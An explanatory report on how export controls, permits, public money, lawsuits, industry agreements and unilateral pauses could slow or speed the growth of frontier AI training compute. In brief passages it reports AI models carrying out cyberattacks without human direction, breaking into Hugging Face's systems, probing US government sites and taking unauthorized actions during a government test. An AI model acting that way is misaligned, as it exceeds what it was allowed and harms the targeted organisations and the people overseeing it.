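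The government didn't publish the letter. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to get around the models' safety controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license, as officials had regularly done for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such a decision doesn't need many people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

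The order applied to two finished models, and there is no public evidence that it limited the training of new ones. It may have slowed research a little, because foreign staff could no longer work with the company's best models. Even if Anthropic had earned nothing during the 18 days of the withdrawal, it would have lost only about 5 percent of a year's revenue. A training budget 5 percent smaller delays a trend of fivefold growth a year by about 12 days. Anthropic still had other models to sell, and its revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included the withdrawal.

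Developers train larger models because they expect to sell them, so a longer ban that kept new models off the market for a year or two would remove the reason for the spending. Investors could react well before the revenue ran out, especially if they couldn't tell which company would be next. Just Security notes that the government didn't explain why it had chosen Anthropic. According to DW, the government soon also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So interventions in releases can begin as a firm-specific shock and become a common one within weeks.

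### Chip controls and the Chinese frontier

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese developers have to use weaker American chips or domestic ones, which makes large systems more expensive and limits how many they can build. China has also struggled to make its own AI chips because it can neither import nor produce the most important lithography machines.

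China's share of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15 percent by March 2025. The timing of the fall fits the export controls, but the researchers aren't sure that the earlier rise was real, because a few extra systems could have produced it. Chinese training runs also seem to have lagged. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, used about half as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

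The controls can't explain the whole gap. Chinese AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would have trained smaller models even with unrestricted access to chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also may not be the largest Chinese run, and its developer had good reason to look for methods that need less compute. The controls very probably made the largest Chinese runs smaller, but the public data don't show by how much.

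The export controls on chips to China had little or no visible effect on the world record for training compute. No record-setting model since GPT-3 has come from China, even before the controls began. Other buyers could get the chips that Chinese companies couldn't, so the controls may even have slightly helped American developers while supply was short.

The main effect of US export controls has been to make the compute trend more dependent on US decisions, though they have not changed the record so far. Without the controls, a Chinese developer might have been close enough to continue the trend if American developers stopped.

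Chip policy can also change quickly. The Biden administration introduced a rule that put conditions on chip exports to countries outside a group of close allies, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A forecast of chip supply several years ahead therefore has to allow for both tighter and looser policy.

A limit on chip sales within the United States, which no American government has tried, would slow the growth of the largest training run much more than a limit on exports. If no developer could buy new chips, the largest run could keep growing at the old rate for only about another year, by using chips taken from research and from serving customers.

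### Permits, power and public money

According to Pilz and colleagues, the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, while computing performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. If governments refused to let the largest sites draw more power, those sites' computing power would grow only as fast as efficiency, doubling about every 2.4 years at that rate (ln 2 / ln 1.34).

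Developers could partly avoid such a limit by splitting a training run between sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for the first Gemini models and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They could also build elsewhere, because states, counties and local utilities make many of the decisions about land and power in the United States. One refused permit would therefore have little effect, while a national rule on grid connections would have a large one, though mostly on data centers due to open years later.

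Permits are also the easiest way for governments to speed up the trend. On past trends, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on growth. The US government started programs in 2025 to support large data centers. But faster permits help only where power is the scarcest input. If memory or packaging is scarcer, a company with a new building and a grid connection still has to wait for chips. Slowing growth is easier, because a government can do it by limiting any one essential input.

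Public money can raise the trend, but the size of private budgets now limits its effect. If the US government added $100 billion to the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, the total would rise by 14 percent, equal to about one month of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. A subsidy fixed at $100 billion a year would matter less as private budgets grew.

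The result is very different if a government puts its money into one training run. A budget of $20 billion, the limit Carey once set for a technology company, would buy about 3.5×10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2026, at the prices implied by Grok 4's cost and the improvement in chips since then. That is seven times what the fivefold trend implies for that date. The record would jump more than a year ahead of the trend, then stay flat until other developers caught up. Such a run would need about 3.7 million H100-equivalents for nine months, more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, so the government would have to take chips from other users. This is technically possible, but no government has announced such a plan.

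### Asking a court to stop training

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). These companies own the five developers with the most compute, so one judge could in principle stop all five.

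Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs cite cyberattacks that AI systems carried out without human direction, and the executives' own warnings about catastrophe. They list practices they consider unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. They argue that they can sue because the dangers forced them to divert resources from their other work.

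No court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs are asking for an exceptionally broad order under a general business law, and the companies would certainly appeal it. It is also unclear how far a California court could control training in other states or countries. A narrower order might have little effect on compute. If it blocked only the release of new models, for example, the companies could keep training and hope to win on appeal.

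Florida's attorney general has tried something similar against one company, asking a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without a third party's approval (Downing 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Even if the judge agreed, the other four developers could continue, and the training compute record might fall only a few weeks behind its trend. The California plaintiffs would have a much larger effect if they won, because they sued every developer near the top.

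### Agreements among a few companies

A government doesn't have to use force if it can get a handful of executives to agree. On September 29, 2026, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The first five own the five leading developers, and Nvidia designs most of their chips.

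Neither of these commitments limits training compute, so they probably won't affect the trend. The accord is relevant because it was easy to include nearly every company at the frontier. If the same companies agreed to let their largest runs grow only twofold a year, the largest run after three years would use about a sixteenth of the compute that the fivefold trend implies (8/125). A similar agreement among the thousands of organizations that use AI chips would be hopeless to negotiate.

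An agreement has to include every developer near the top, because a single one can set the record. Based on estimates of total capacity, if only SpaceXAI stayed outside and kept growing at the old rate, the record would fall about 8 months behind the old trend and no further.

Private agreements also carry a legal risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement can look more like a cartel when there are fewer rivals. This gives companies a reason to want the government involved. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training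 following rogue agent hacks*).

### Pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. One can defend that decision simply by calculating how much a pause would delay the record. If the leader pauses and then resumes its old growth, while the others carry on as before, the pause delays the record by its own length or by the time the next developer needs to catch up, whichever is shorter. By total capacity at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind would have needed about three weeks to catch up with OpenAI. A two-week pause by OpenAI would therefore have delayed the record by two weeks, and a year-long pause by only about three weeks. Anthropic was third by this measure, so it could have stopped for good without changing the record. It would have lost customers and probably staff, and its rivals would have had less competition.

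The argument supports a pause that includes everyone. Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in a June post, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Critics think Anthropic is using its rivals as an excuse. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organizers cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

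The arithmetic also assumes that nobody reacts to the pause, which is its weakest point. Suppose the leader stops for a year, and there is a probability q that all the others stop with it. The expected delay in months is then

12q + 0.7(1 − q).

The two terms are equal when q, the chance of being copied, is about 5.5 percent. Above that, most of the expected effect comes from the other developers' response. A pause could also backfire if rivals saw a chance to take the lead and spent more, as the contest model suggests they might.

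Events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of how AI companies react when a rival pauses training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. tbreak reported that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while the company completed smaller-scale training and tests. In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if developers followed the safeguards in its new report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

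The two companies had a common reason to stop, although this looks like one developer copying another. Anthropic's pause followed incidents with its own models, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Nolan adds a third possible cause, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Two companies' decisions in one summer are not enough evidence to separate these causes.

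AI companies endorse each other's calls to slow down faster than they copy each other's pauses. When Amodei called on September 12 for AI companies to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. OpenAI paused training again two weeks later after more incidents and said it expected to do so again. None of this shows that any of them reduced their plans for computing capacity, and after a pause of a few weeks the chips are still available for a larger run.

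Restraint has also had a mixed effect on governments. Days before the accord, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But Florida's lawyers used OpenAI's safety warnings as evidence against it, and the California plaintiffs did the same with warnings from all five companies. A developer that admits a danger makes it easier for others to demand limits on the whole industry. Swenson notes that Congress may also become more willing to regulate AI now that the Democrats have won control of it.

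The argument against pausing alone is weaker for the United States than for any single company, because the country's lead is years or many months rather than weeks. If every American developer stopped for six months, Chinese developers probably couldn't pass the record in that time. But they would get closer, and if the stop were permanent, they would eventually take the lead. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls. Export controls would lengthen the American lead, giving the United States more time to pause without losing it.
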